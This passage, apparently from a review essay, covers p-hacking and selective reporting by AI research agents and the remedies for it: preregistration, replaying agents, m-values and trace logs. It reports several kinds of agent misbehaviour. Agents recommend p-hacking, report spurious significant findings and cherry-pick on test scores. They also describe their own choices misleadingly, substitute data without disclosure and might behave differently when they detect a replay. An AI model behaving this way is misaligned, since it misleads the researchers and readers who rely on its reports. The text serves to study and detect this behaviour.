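Researchers wrote the prompts for those studies. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Meta employees used an agent for their own work. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the groups' behavior. Meta's agent retrieves and checks the results of these tests, and people decide whether to launch.

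Meta designed the agent to prevent invented numbers. The language model chooses which procedures to run, and ordinary code computes every figure in the tables and charts. This protects the calculations but doesn't prevent selective analysis. Daley and colleagues say that experimenters want positive results, and that "in a number of sessions" the agent recommended p-hacking to get them, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. It also helped some experimenters search for a significant result or for reasons to exclude inconvenient data.

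Randomisation did not prevent this, because an experimenter can still choose among metrics, groups of users and time periods after the test has run. Ten metrics, five groups and four periods make 200 comparisons. If the new version changes nothing, about ten will be significant at the 5% level on average, even if the comparisons are correlated. A search like that once took an analyst hours, but the agent answers each request in seconds.

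Meta now audits finished sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added after the results came in, and experiments extended after someone saw interim results. Employees may examine any data when looking for a fault, but a decision to launch should be based on the metrics, success criteria and duration they set beforehand.

Daley and colleagues do not say how many sessions involved p-hacking, so their account cannot show how common it is. But they had a real interest in the answer, and their account shows that agents sometimes suggest p-hacking themselves.

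### When agents hold firm

The requests that agents refused mostly sounded like misconduct. Agents complied more often when the request resembled ordinary research, such as collecting more data, exploring alternatives or finding a good reason for an exclusion. No model refused every time. Claude always refused to remove outliers after the fact in Kawahara and Iwase's test, but it usually agreed to optional stopping, and Claude Code's verdicts were the ones that reversed.

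Newer models have not solved the problem. Gunsilius and colleagues asked four agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, for a compelling finding in data with no effects, and the agents reported significant results 54% to 98% of the time. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) raises the possibility that the most capable models give less stable conclusions when a task is reframed. If so, choosing a model by its benchmark scores could make the problem worse.

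Better refusals would help against users who knowingly ask for p-hacking, but would help less when an AI scientist's prompt simply makes publication the goal. A blanket refusal to run many analyses would also block good research. Running 20 regressions is a robustness check if the paper reports all of them and p-hacking if it reports only the best one, so the two look identical when the agent runs the regressions.

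Human supervision of the agent may not be enough either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial in which 50 people experienced in causal analysis worked with a coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent favoured. Participants chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

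Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake. But p-hacking exploits choices like these, and the participants did not know that the agent had been assigned a preference. When the researchers later asked them to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

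## Preregistration, replay and the range of possible analyses

The tutoring researcher could publish the finding about girls and maths because readers saw one analysis and couldn't know about the others. A researcher can prevent this by committing to a single analysis in advance. Otherwise, someone has to work out afterwards how far the results influenced the choice of analysis, or what other reasonable analyses would have found.

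### Committing to a plan

A researcher who preregisters a study records the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the results, usually on a website that dates the plan. For the tutoring programme, the plan might be to compare the average exam marks of all pupils with one two-sided test at the 5% level. The researcher may still look at girls' maths marks afterwards, but has to label that analysis as exploratory so that readers know not to take its p-value of 0.03 at face value.

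In a Registered Report, a journal sends the plan to reviewers before the researcher collects any data. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results are. This removes most of the motive for p-hacking, because a null result gets published too.

Positive results are much rarer when studies are registered in advance. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published after 2000, when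 researchers had to register trials in advance, only two did.

Both comparisons are observational. Psychologists may choose a Registered Report when they doubt the hypothesis, and new heart drugs now have to beat better treatments than earlier drugs did. The psychology figures also can't separate p-hacking from unpublished null results. Still, a gap of 52 percentage points is hard to explain without substantial selective reporting.

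### When the agent has already seen the data

The date on a preregistered plan shows when the researcher filed it, but not what the researcher knew at the time. This hardly matters for a new trial, because there are no data yet. With a public dataset, a dishonest researcher could always analyse the data first and then "preregister" the best result, but this used to take days or weeks. The agents that Miao and colleagues tested each fitted 100 statistical models in about 15 minutes, for $1.68.

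An agent can also spoil an analysis plan without anyone meaning to cheat. Gunsilius and colleagues logged almost 3,000 agent sessions on the same economics question. In the first tenth of their steps, 94% of the agents inspected the data, and 98% ran some analysis before writing a script. A plan that an agent writes at that point already reflects the results.

One solution is to have someone else hold the data until the agent has filed its plan, much as some safety experiments freeze an agent's plan before scoring it. Another is to let the agent explore half the data and test its chosen finding on the other half, although the smaller sample makes real effects harder to detect. Gunsilius and colleagues object that both approaches restrict the free exploration that makes agents useful. That's true, but a researcher who already knows which question matters loses little from this restriction.

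Studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument are harder to protect. For example, a researcher might ask a model to read 1,000 customer complaints and count the angry ones. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template for studies of this general kind. The researcher fixes the model version and settings, commits to the exact prompts, discloses any pilot tests and separates planned analyses from exploratory ones. The template removes many of the usual choices, but it relies on the researcher to be honest about the pilots. The model is always available, so the researcher can run the entire study and see the result before filing the plan.

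### Preregistering for a model that is not out yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose preregistering a study before the model it will use is released. The researcher develops the prompt on current models, then files a plan that contains the prompt, the settings, the statistical test and a rule for which future models are eligible. The researcher runs the study on the first eligible model that comes out, and cannot have tuned the prompt to that model because it was not yet available.

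The rule must be precise enough that an outsider can tell whether any new release qualifies. Otherwise, a researcher who dislikes the answer could decide the model didn't count.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 came from a human or an AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so presumably humans wrote all of them. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

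The team ran 20 models from four companies, with 11 combinations of prompt and settings. Some prompts were neutral and others leaned towards the false conclusion. A combination counted as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. The team then checked whether the same combination worked on the next model released.

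The hack failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). The team also followed its own protocol and filed a plan on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it. Even when the researcher picked the most promising combination, the protocol stopped at least 60% of the hacks. Real effects that the team added to the diary data survived the change of model about as well as they survived a repeat with the same model.

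These success rates are less impressive than they look because the bar for a hack was so low. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. As Thomas and colleagues note, the diary rate would have to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 hacks got that far. About 24% of all the valid diary results in the paper reached 53%, so a combination picked at random would have failed about 76% of the time, slightly more often than the hacks did. Most of the diary hacks were probably quirks in how one model answered those 100 questions, and switching to almost any other model would have removed them.

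In the reviews, only about 12% of all results reached the threshold, but 26% of the hacks carried over to the next model. Some of those prompts therefore had a lasting effect, and a determined researcher would look for prompts of that kind.

The protocol is still useful, mainly because it gives the researcher only one attempt. That commitment is believable because the model has not been released when the researcher files. The protocol also adds little delay, since the median wait for the next model was about ten days for someone who filed on a random day in the study period.

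But short waits also make it easy to try again. If each hack has a 27% chance of carrying over and attempts are independent, a researcher who files a new plan after every release has about a 79% chance of at least one success in five attempts. At the pace of releases in the study, five attempts take less than three months. Registries have some defences against this. AsPredicted flags nearly identical plans, and the Open Science Framework eventually makes every plan public.

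The protocol only helps when a language model produces the data. Waiting for a new model doesn't help if an agent is analysing an old survey, because the survey answers stay the same and the agent can already read them.

### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues let the agent explore freely, and they correct its p-value afterwards. Their method relies on restarting the agent with the same instructions and no memory of its earlier work, to see whether it chooses the same analysis when the data are slightly different. They could not do this with a human analyst, who would remember the first attempt.

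Their main test, which produced the false findings mentioned earlier, used an invented employment programme. They simulated 100 datasets, each with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two dates. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged it to explore. The agent reported a significant finding 54% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5, 74% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 88% with GPT-6.1-Sol and 98% with GPT-6-Luna.

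The correction works as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset, reports a p-value and saves a script that repeats only its chosen analysis.
2. A program draws many random subsamples, each typically a tenth of the data, and runs the saved script on them. It sorts them into favourable subsamples, where the script gives a p-value no higher than the reported one, and unfavourable subsamples, where the p-value is higher.
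3. A fresh copy of the agent receives the original prompt and one subsample, and does the whole job again. After it has committed to an analysis, it compares that analysis with the original one and records whether they match.

If the agent chooses the original analysis more often on favourable subsamples than on unfavourable ones, the p-value probably influenced its choice. Equal rates would give no sign of such influence.

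The selection multiplier, λ, measures the strength of this influence. For a reported p-value p,

λ = P(agent chooses the analysis, given that its p-value is at most p) / P(agent chooses the analysis),

and the corrected p-value is λ × p.

Suppose the true effect is zero. The analysis then gives a p-value of 0.03 or less in 3% of possible datasets, but readers see it only when the agent chooses to report it. If the agent is four times as likely as average to report it when the p-value is that low, 12% of the reported cases will have such a p-value. The p-value corrected for this selective reporting is therefore 0.12.

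Here is the full calculation for the tutoring example, with an agent doing the analysis. It reports the maths marks of girls who attended regularly, with p = 0.03. Someone then replays it on 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable subsamples, and it chooses the same analysis on 40 of the favourable ones and 10 of the unfavourable ones. If tutoring has no effect, favourable datasets turn up only 3% of the time, so the agent's overall chance of choosing this analysis is

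0.03 × 0.40 + 0.97 × 0.10 = 0.109.

The multiplier is 0.40 / 0.109, or about 3.7, so the corrected p-value is 0.11 and the finding is no longer significant. If the agent had chosen the analysis ten times in each group, λ would be 1 and the p-value would stay at 0.03.

### How well replay works

Gunsilius and colleagues allow for the limited number of replays by counting a finding as significant only if the upper confidence limit of the corrected p-value is below 0.05. With this rule, GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings on the employment data fell from 98% to 5.1%. The team also took data from three published studies and replaced the real treatment with a meaningless one. On these data, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%.

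The correction also discards some true findings. When the team made the programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, the replay test detected an effect in 49.5% of datasets. A test with employment fixed in advance as the outcome detected it in 78.8%. With a rise of 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99%. Preregistration is therefore better than replay, which is meant for people who want the agent to find the outcome, when someone can name the right outcome beforehand.

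A result can also stay significant after correction. In one application, GPT-6-Luna analysed survey data for an imaginary team that favoured more open immigration and wanted the most compelling finding for a policy event. The agent reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less supportive of government help for the unemployed, with p = 0.0123. It chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. These counts give λ = 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.0299.

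The agent, Luna, ran the same regression on six outcomes and picked the one with the clearest negative estimate. In its log, it described the extra regressions more flatteringly, as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", so someone who read only that message would have found nothing to correct.

Agents' own corrections for multiple testing also vary widely from run to run. On data about a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and corrected its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When the team replayed the agent on subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Replay gave a corrected p-value of 0.053. Agents also tend to put their corrections where few people will look. In the employment test, the opening of the report gave the corrected figure for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the agent.

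A model can behave well on one dataset and badly on another, so a good record on one doesn't justify skipping the check on the next. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a λ of almost exactly 1. Although it was prompted for the most statistically compelling result, it declined to lead with that result in 97% of its replays. On the employment data, it reported a false finding 74% of the time.

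### What replay assumes and what it costs

The method requires a prompt that does not depend on the data. If a person sees a dull result and rewords the prompt, replaying the final version will leave out the person's part in the search.

It also requires the agent to run its analysis correctly, describe it truthfully and judge matches accurately. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent", and it is a weakness in a method meant to catch agents that mislead. A second model can check the matches, as one did for the minimum-wage data, but it relies on each agent's description of its own analysis.

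The agent must also behave on small subsamples roughly as it does on the full data. If it chooses an analysis because of some other pattern that is obvious in 2,000 records but invisible in 200, the replays will give the wrong multiplier, and more replays will only estimate that wrong multiplier more precisely. The subsamples must also consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries, which rules out most time series and maps.

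Finally, the agent has to choose the original analysis often enough for the rate to be measurable, which a vague prompt makes difficult. In the employment test, Luna returned to its original analysis on about 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of unfavourable ones, and 19 of its 99 findings never came up again. The method counts those 19 as not significant. This is safe, but it gives the most creative agent the least credit for a true discovery.

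The simulations used 240 to 640 replays per finding, and the minimum-wage study used 3,000. At $1.68 per run, the price Miao and colleagues paid for a different agent and task, 640 replays would cost about $1,075 and 3,000 about $5,000. Spending that much is reasonable for a result that will affect policy, but far too much for every claim in a paper that cost $9 to write.

### Opposing analyses that both pass review

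Miao and colleagues ask how unusual a result is compared with the results of other reasonable analyses of the same data. They began with an experiment on how beliefs affect an analysis, using four disputed questions: how immigration changes attitudes to the welfare state, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether a certain balance of gut bacteria influences body weight.

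The researchers wrote two opposing personas for each question, such as a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and one who wants them relaxed. Every agent had the same data and the same instruction to analyse them rigorously, and no prompt asked for a particular result. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each one fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. There were 20 agents per persona, who produced 160 reports in total.

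The agents' findings leaned toward the beliefs of their assigned personas. On immigration, the average estimates of the two camps differed by 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants. Human research teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same data. The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real connection with welfare attitudes. The two camps' estimates still differed by 0.8 points, so the agents were finding support for their assigned beliefs in noise.

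The two camps reported almost the same results in the first round and diverged over the next nine. In the logs, two agents with opposing personas each found a small negative link between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries explained it and added controls for them. A careful researcher might do either, but the agents introduced bias by being more suspicious of unwelcome results. They then widened the gap by choosing a main finding that suited their persona better than their average model did.

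Reviewers had little chance of noticing this. An AI agent first checked each analysis and repaired mistakes. An AI reviewer running on a different model then passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Human experts with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field read 40 of the reports, three experts to each, and at least two of the three passed the report in 31 cases (78%). The AI reviewer's pass rates for opposing personas did not differ significantly.

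The experts did not agree closely with one another, so the 78% is a rough figure. But stricter reviewers would not have solved the problem. Each reviewer read a summary of one analysis and judged whether a competent researcher could defend it, and usually one could. The summary did not mention the other 99 models, and a reviewer cannot tell from one defensible analysis that its author passed over many others.

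### The m-value

The m-value fills in this missing context. Take the observed data as fixed, and let T be the result of a defensible analysis picked at random from those that someone might have run. T could be an estimate or a z-score, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. For a reported result t,

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}.

If 20 of 1,000 alternative analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, then m = 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The doubling allows for unusually low results as well as unusually high ones, as in a two-sided p-value.

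A p-value accounts for how a result could vary with new data under a fixed analysis, while an m-value accounts for how it could vary across different analyses of the same data. A result can therefore have a tiny p-value and still depend on an odd choice of method. One human team reported a negative effect of immigration with a z-score of −12.2, which would be overwhelming evidence if theirs were the only reasonable analysis, but its m-value of 0.03 suggests that the result depended on an unusual choice of method.

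Miao and colleagues estimate m with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes personas for and against the claim, plus a neutral one. Twenty agents per persona then analyse the data, and the system logs every model they fit, including those the agents don't choose. For immigration, this produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed quality checks and an AI review. The set cost about $100, and anyone can use it to judge any number of claims about the same question.

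The middle 95% of z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so defensible analyses of these data can support a strong negative effect or a significant positive one. The range of the estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. Most of the uncertainty about this question comes from the choice of analysis, and an ordinary paper does not report that uncertainty.

The team then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the humans had chosen at random from the agents' analyses, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and among the humans' statistically significant analyses it was 40%, compared with 17% among the agents'. The researchers see this as a sign of selective reporting. It may be, but about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that never appeared in the agents' set, and an analysis can look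 extreme because none of the agents tried it.

The method's main weakness is that an m-value is only as reliable as the set of alternative analyses behind it. A small m-value shows that the result is unusual, but an unusual analysis is sometimes the best one, for example when only one analyst has noticed a serious flaw in the standard approach. A large m-value doesn't guarantee that the result is sound, because all the alternatives may share the same flaw.

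The personas have also stopped working on newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment after rebuilding a data file that listed the wrong country for some respondents. With Sonnet 4.6, they got nearly the same gap as before. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, not one agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. This is good news about the models, but it makes the m-value harder to estimate, because the personas were meant to make the agents try different analyses. If newer agents all choose similar analyses, the range will be narrow and reasonable work by humans will look extreme.

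GPT-6-Luna's finding about help for the unemployed shows that the m-value and λ can lead to different conclusions. Its m-value of 0.23 was unremarkable, because many other analyses gave a result at least as negative. But its λ of 2.42 showed that Luna was more likely to choose an analysis when its p-value was low. The two figures are compatible, because the result was typical but its original p-value was still too low.

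### How each remedy can fail

| | What it needs | What it can detect | How someone could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | A plan filed before anyone analyses the data | Departures from the plan | Analyse the data first, or file many plans and publish one |
| Preregistering for the next model | Exact prompts, a rule for eligible models and a short wait | Prompts that only work on one model | Find a prompt that misleads most models, or file again after each release |
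| Replay | The original agent, prompt and data, and hundreds of reruns | An agent that favours an analysis when its p-value is low | Reword the prompt after seeing results, or keep the best of many runs |
| m-value | The data and a large set of alternative analyses | Results far from those of most other analyses | Pick a convenient result inside the normal range, or influence the set of alternatives |

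The m-value is the easiest of these to get around when the normal range is wide. On the immigration question, an operator who wanted a positive effect could look for an analysis with a z-score of 2.5 (p ≈ 0.01), and one who wanted a negative effect could look for a z-score of −4. Both results would be significant and they would contradict each other, but neither would have an m-value below 0.05. The method is good at showing readers that the data could support either conclusion, so a journal should ask for the whole range, not only the m-value of one result.

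Replaying the agent alone doesn't account for selection by its operator. Suppose someone runs an agent 20 times on data with no effect, corrects each p-value and publishes the lowest. Each correction is valid for its own run, but choosing among the runs reintroduces the multiple-testing problem. In principle, the replays could include this step by running the agent 20 times on every subsample and keeping the lowest corrected p-value each time. That would require 20 times as many runs, and the operator would have to disclose the original 20.

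An agent might also behave differently if it can tell that it is in a replay. In early trials, agents noticed that the documentation described a larger dataset than the one they had, so Gunsilius and colleagues had to edit the documentation for each subsample. There is no evidence that any agent has used such clues to hide selective analysis. But training agents to get a low λ could reward them for being consistent on small samples and selective on large ones.

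All of these remedies work better when someone other than the person who wants the result runs the check. A journal could itself hold the data until the author files a plan, replay the agent, or commission a set of alternative analyses. To replay the agent, the journal needs the exact model that the author used, so it has to do this before the company retires that model. It also needs a full account of how many times the author ran the agent, but an author who ran it 20 times can delete the folders from 19 of those runs.

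## Selecting benchmarks and runs in machine-learning experiments

The main result of many machine-learning papers is a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, compared with the scores of earlier methods. These papers contain no p-value to correct, but an agent can search for a high score much as it would search for a significant result.

A team testing a new method for classifying photographs usually divides the photographs into three sets. It trains the model on the training set, compares versions of the model on the validation set, and evaluates the best version once on the test set. The team could inflate its score by choosing easy benchmarks, or by comparing the versions on the test set, which favours whichever version happens to suit those photographs. It could also calculate several metrics and report the most flattering one, or train the same model many times and report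 only the best run.

The choice of metric can decide which method wins. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared four variants of a tool that looks for interpretable features inside a neural network, training each variant from three random seeds. On each of nine metrics, the same variant won with every seed, but which variant won depended on the metric. On some other standard metrics, each seed produced a different winner.

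### The best of many runs

Two runs of the same training code rarely give exactly the same score, because training starts from random values and usually takes the examples in random order. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected score of the best of n runs is then

μ + cₙσ, where cₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below x. The integral covers every case in which one run has the value x and the other n − 1 runs fall below it. The factor n appears because any of the runs could be the highest.

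*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n values, which is exactly twice cₙ. Halving those figures gives a cₙ of 1.54 for ten runs and 2.51 for 100. The last column below is calculated from these values for a method that averages 80% accuracy, with a standard deviation of one percentage point.

| Runs | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
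|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 81.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 81.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 82.5% |

If an older method also averages 80%, a team that reports the best of ten runs will appear to have improved on it by 1.5 points, even though the two methods are equally good. Another 90 runs add only one more point, so most of the inflation comes from the first ten.

Reporting the best run also favours unstable methods. A method that averages 79% with a standard deviation of three points has a lower average than the method in the table, but the best of its ten runs has an expected score of 83.6%.

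Small test sets make the problem worse because they add chance variation to the scores. If ten programs guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, the best will score 57.5% on average, according to *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024). With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessing programs for the best to average that score.

Researchers were selectively reporting their best results before AI scientists existed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) gives examples from research on programs that learn to play Atari games. One paper reported the highest of ten evaluations made during training, and another took the best of eight settings separately for each game. Researchers sometimes defend this practice on the grounds that a real user could also run a program many times and keep the best result. In that case, the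 method being tested is "run it ten times and keep the best", so the researcher should repeat that whole procedure several times and give competing methods ten runs as well. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposes reporting the expected best score for each number of tries, which lets readers compare methods at equal effort.

Keeping the best run is reasonable when the aim is to find something useful. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an agent working on one scientific problem found a valuable new way to set up training in only two of four runs. The two failures do not make the discovery less valuable, although its score still needs checking on new data.

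It also matters whether a paper credits a gain to the program or to the idea behind it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models write five programs for each of four ideas on 18 classification tasks. They selected the idea with the best average score, kept its best program, and compared that program with twelve new implementations of the same idea on a separate part of the data. The kept programs beat the baseline by 0.48 points when the models had a tight budget for writing code and by 0.80 points when they had more freedom. The new programs beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35 points, so more than half of the gain disappeared in both cases. But these averages count failed programs as large losses, and a few tasks account for most of the gap between kept and new programs. The median gap was only about 0.03 points.

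### An invented task for AI scientists

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether AI scientists inflate their results in these ways. Shah is the TMLR editor who later interviewed authors about their papers. The team studied The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, another open-source system that reviews literature, runs experiments and writes reports.

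A language model may have seen well-known benchmarks during its training, so the team invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts some rows and rejects the others. For example, it might accept a row only if it contains exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red. Other conditions concern whether the number of squares is even, or which of two shapes appears first. The AI scientist has to build a classifier that predicts whether the rule accepts a row.

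To study the choice of benchmarks, Luo and colleagues offered automated AI scientists 20 datasets of increasing difficulty and asked them to choose four. To hide the difficulty, they gave the datasets random names and shuffled the list for every run, but they also listed an invented "best previous score" for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist-v2 favored easy datasets, making 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the team removed the previous scores, that share fell to 18%, about what random choice would give.

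Choosing easy datasets leads to high scores but not necessarily large improvements, since a method can't beat a previous score of 97% by more than three points. Both systems also chose their datasets before running any experiments, so this test could not detect a system that drops a benchmark after a bad result.

To check whether the systems learned from the test data, the team then flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would now score about 80% or 70%, so a score well above that would suggest that the system had used those labels. Agent Laboratory scored above this limit in one of 20 runs, by one point. The AI Scientist-v2 did so in five of 20 runs, scoring 100% in three of them.

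Instead of peeking, the systems had used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, presumably without the flipped labels. Some of the papers did not mention this, so their readers would think the system had a perfect score on the real benchmark.

The test of metrics used two equally sensible measures of accuracy. One gives each row a weight equal to the number of different shapes in it:

shape-weighted accuracy = (total weight of correctly classified rows) / (total weight of all rows).

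The other metric does the same with colours. The team could make either metric look worse than the other by adding wrong labels to rows with all four shapes or to rows with all four colours. A system could then make its method look better by reporting only the metric with the higher score.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system did this deliberately. When the prompt listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, even when it was the less flattering one. When the colour metric came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist-v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs, but in 16 it replaced both with something else, such as training loss. The experiment could not determine whether those substitutes were more flattering.

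### Selecting on test scores

The clearest problem appeared when the systems chose which experiment to develop or report. From each of 20 projects per system, Luo and colleagues took five experiments with a clear order from best to worst on the training, validation and test sets. They reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment on training and validation data had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores, as it should at this stage, would still choose the same experiment. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

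| | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory chose the best experiment on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the worst one | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 chose the best experiment on training and validation data | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 chose the worst one | 0% | 49% |

The reversed scores are artificial, and a careful researcher would also worry about an experiment that did well in validation and badly on the test. But the researcher should find out why this happened rather than switch to whichever experiment has the highest test score.

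Both systems cherry-picked experiments by their test results without being asked to, because their designers had let the component that ranks experiments see those results. If five experiments are equally good and their test scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, choosing the highest raises the reported score by 1.2 points on average. The team did not measure how much this selection inflated scores in actual papers, and the inflation is probably smaller when validation and test scores mostly agree. Developers could fix the problem by hiding the test results until the system has made its final choice.

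The AI Scientist-v2 has also reported scores that belong to a different experiment. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) re-ran the code behind 12 of its papers and could not confirm the reported score in seven. In four of those, the system had taken a score from another stage of its search. One paper reported 25.39, a figure from an ablation, for a program that scored 22.79. But another of the four reported a score that was too low, so some of these errors may be due to carelessness. Meng and colleagues were comparing the system with their own, and they had to rewrite many of its prompts to make it work on their tasks.

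### What the paper leaves out

A paper that reports 82.5% accuracy reads the same whether that was the only run or the best of 100. To judge how far to discount the score, a reader needs to know how many runs there were and how much their results varied. These are facts about the research process that a reviewer cannot recover by reading the paper more carefully.

A trace log, the full record of what an agent did, can contain the score of every run. If the log lists ten runs that average 80% with a standard deviation of one point, a reported score of 81.5% is about what the best of the ten would reach by chance.

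Luo and colleagues measured how much such records help. For each of the four flaws, they collected 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. They then asked an LLM auditor running on Gemini 2.5 Flash which projects had it, giving the auditor either the paper alone or the paper with its trace logs and code.

| Flaw | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
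|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 49% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection after seeing results | 53.5% | 70% | 27% |
| Overall | 51% | 74% | 30% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper. When it also had the logs and code, the share of flaws it caught rose from 47% to 78%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 44% to 30%. The team concluded that journals and conferences should require logs and code for research by AI scientists.

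The comparison has limits. The auditor knew which flaw to look for and had rules for finding it. The systems rarely or never leaked test data or misused metrics on their own, so the researchers added those flaws by hand, which may make them easier to spot than natural ones. The auditor also received the logs and code together, so the overall figures do not show how much each contributed.

An accuracy of 74% is also too low for automatic rejection. If one project in ten has a given flaw, the auditor would correctly flag 78 out of 1,000 projects and wrongly flag 270, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. The auditor could still help decide which projects a person should examine.

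### What it costs to demand logs

Few AI scientists come with such records. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 systems, 83% had released their code but only 38% had released random seeds or execution traces. No major journal requires authors to submit traces, according to *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026).

*Position* (2026) argues that experiment logs raise hardly any of the privacy, licensing and security problems that code does. That is plausible for a table of training scores, but an agent's full trace contains much more. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its project files. The team also withheld one project's detailed logs because they would have revealed an unpublished paper.

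For anonymous review, *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) proposes letting authors replace confidential text with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Reviewers can later use the hash to confirm that the text is the original, but until then they cannot search the text for discarded runs.

Reading logs takes time, and unorganized files are hard to audit. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports that AI auditors found planted false claims more accurately in that system's structured records than in the records of two other systems. A likely reason, identified in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), is that ordinary logs list an agent's actions without connecting each claim to its evidence.

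A false claim can contain a real number. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 papers that nine AI agents had written about open research problems. An LLM judge had passed only 21 of them on integrity. The team traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Searching the files for the reported number would have missed at least 87% of these errors.

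Alfaqeeh and colleagues then built a program that checks whether a number comes from the right source. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable. But people could also trace most of the numbers it failed to certify, so a journal that treated a failed certification as proof of misconduct would accuse many honest authors.

Some developers are trying to build agents that link claims to their evidence from the start. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that must specify the implementation, comparisons and files needed at each stage. In the developers' own audit, between 3.6% and 16.7% of the system's claims did not match the sources, code or experiments behind them, depending on the task and the type of evidence. Three other systems did worse in every comparison.

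### Incomplete and staged logs

Requiring a complete log for each submitted paper does not reveal runs whose files the author has deleted, even if every line of the log is true.

Authors can also edit logs. When Luo and colleagues added leaked test data to existing projects, they changed the logs to match the altered code so that the examples would be realistic. A dishonest author could use the same access to remove evidence.

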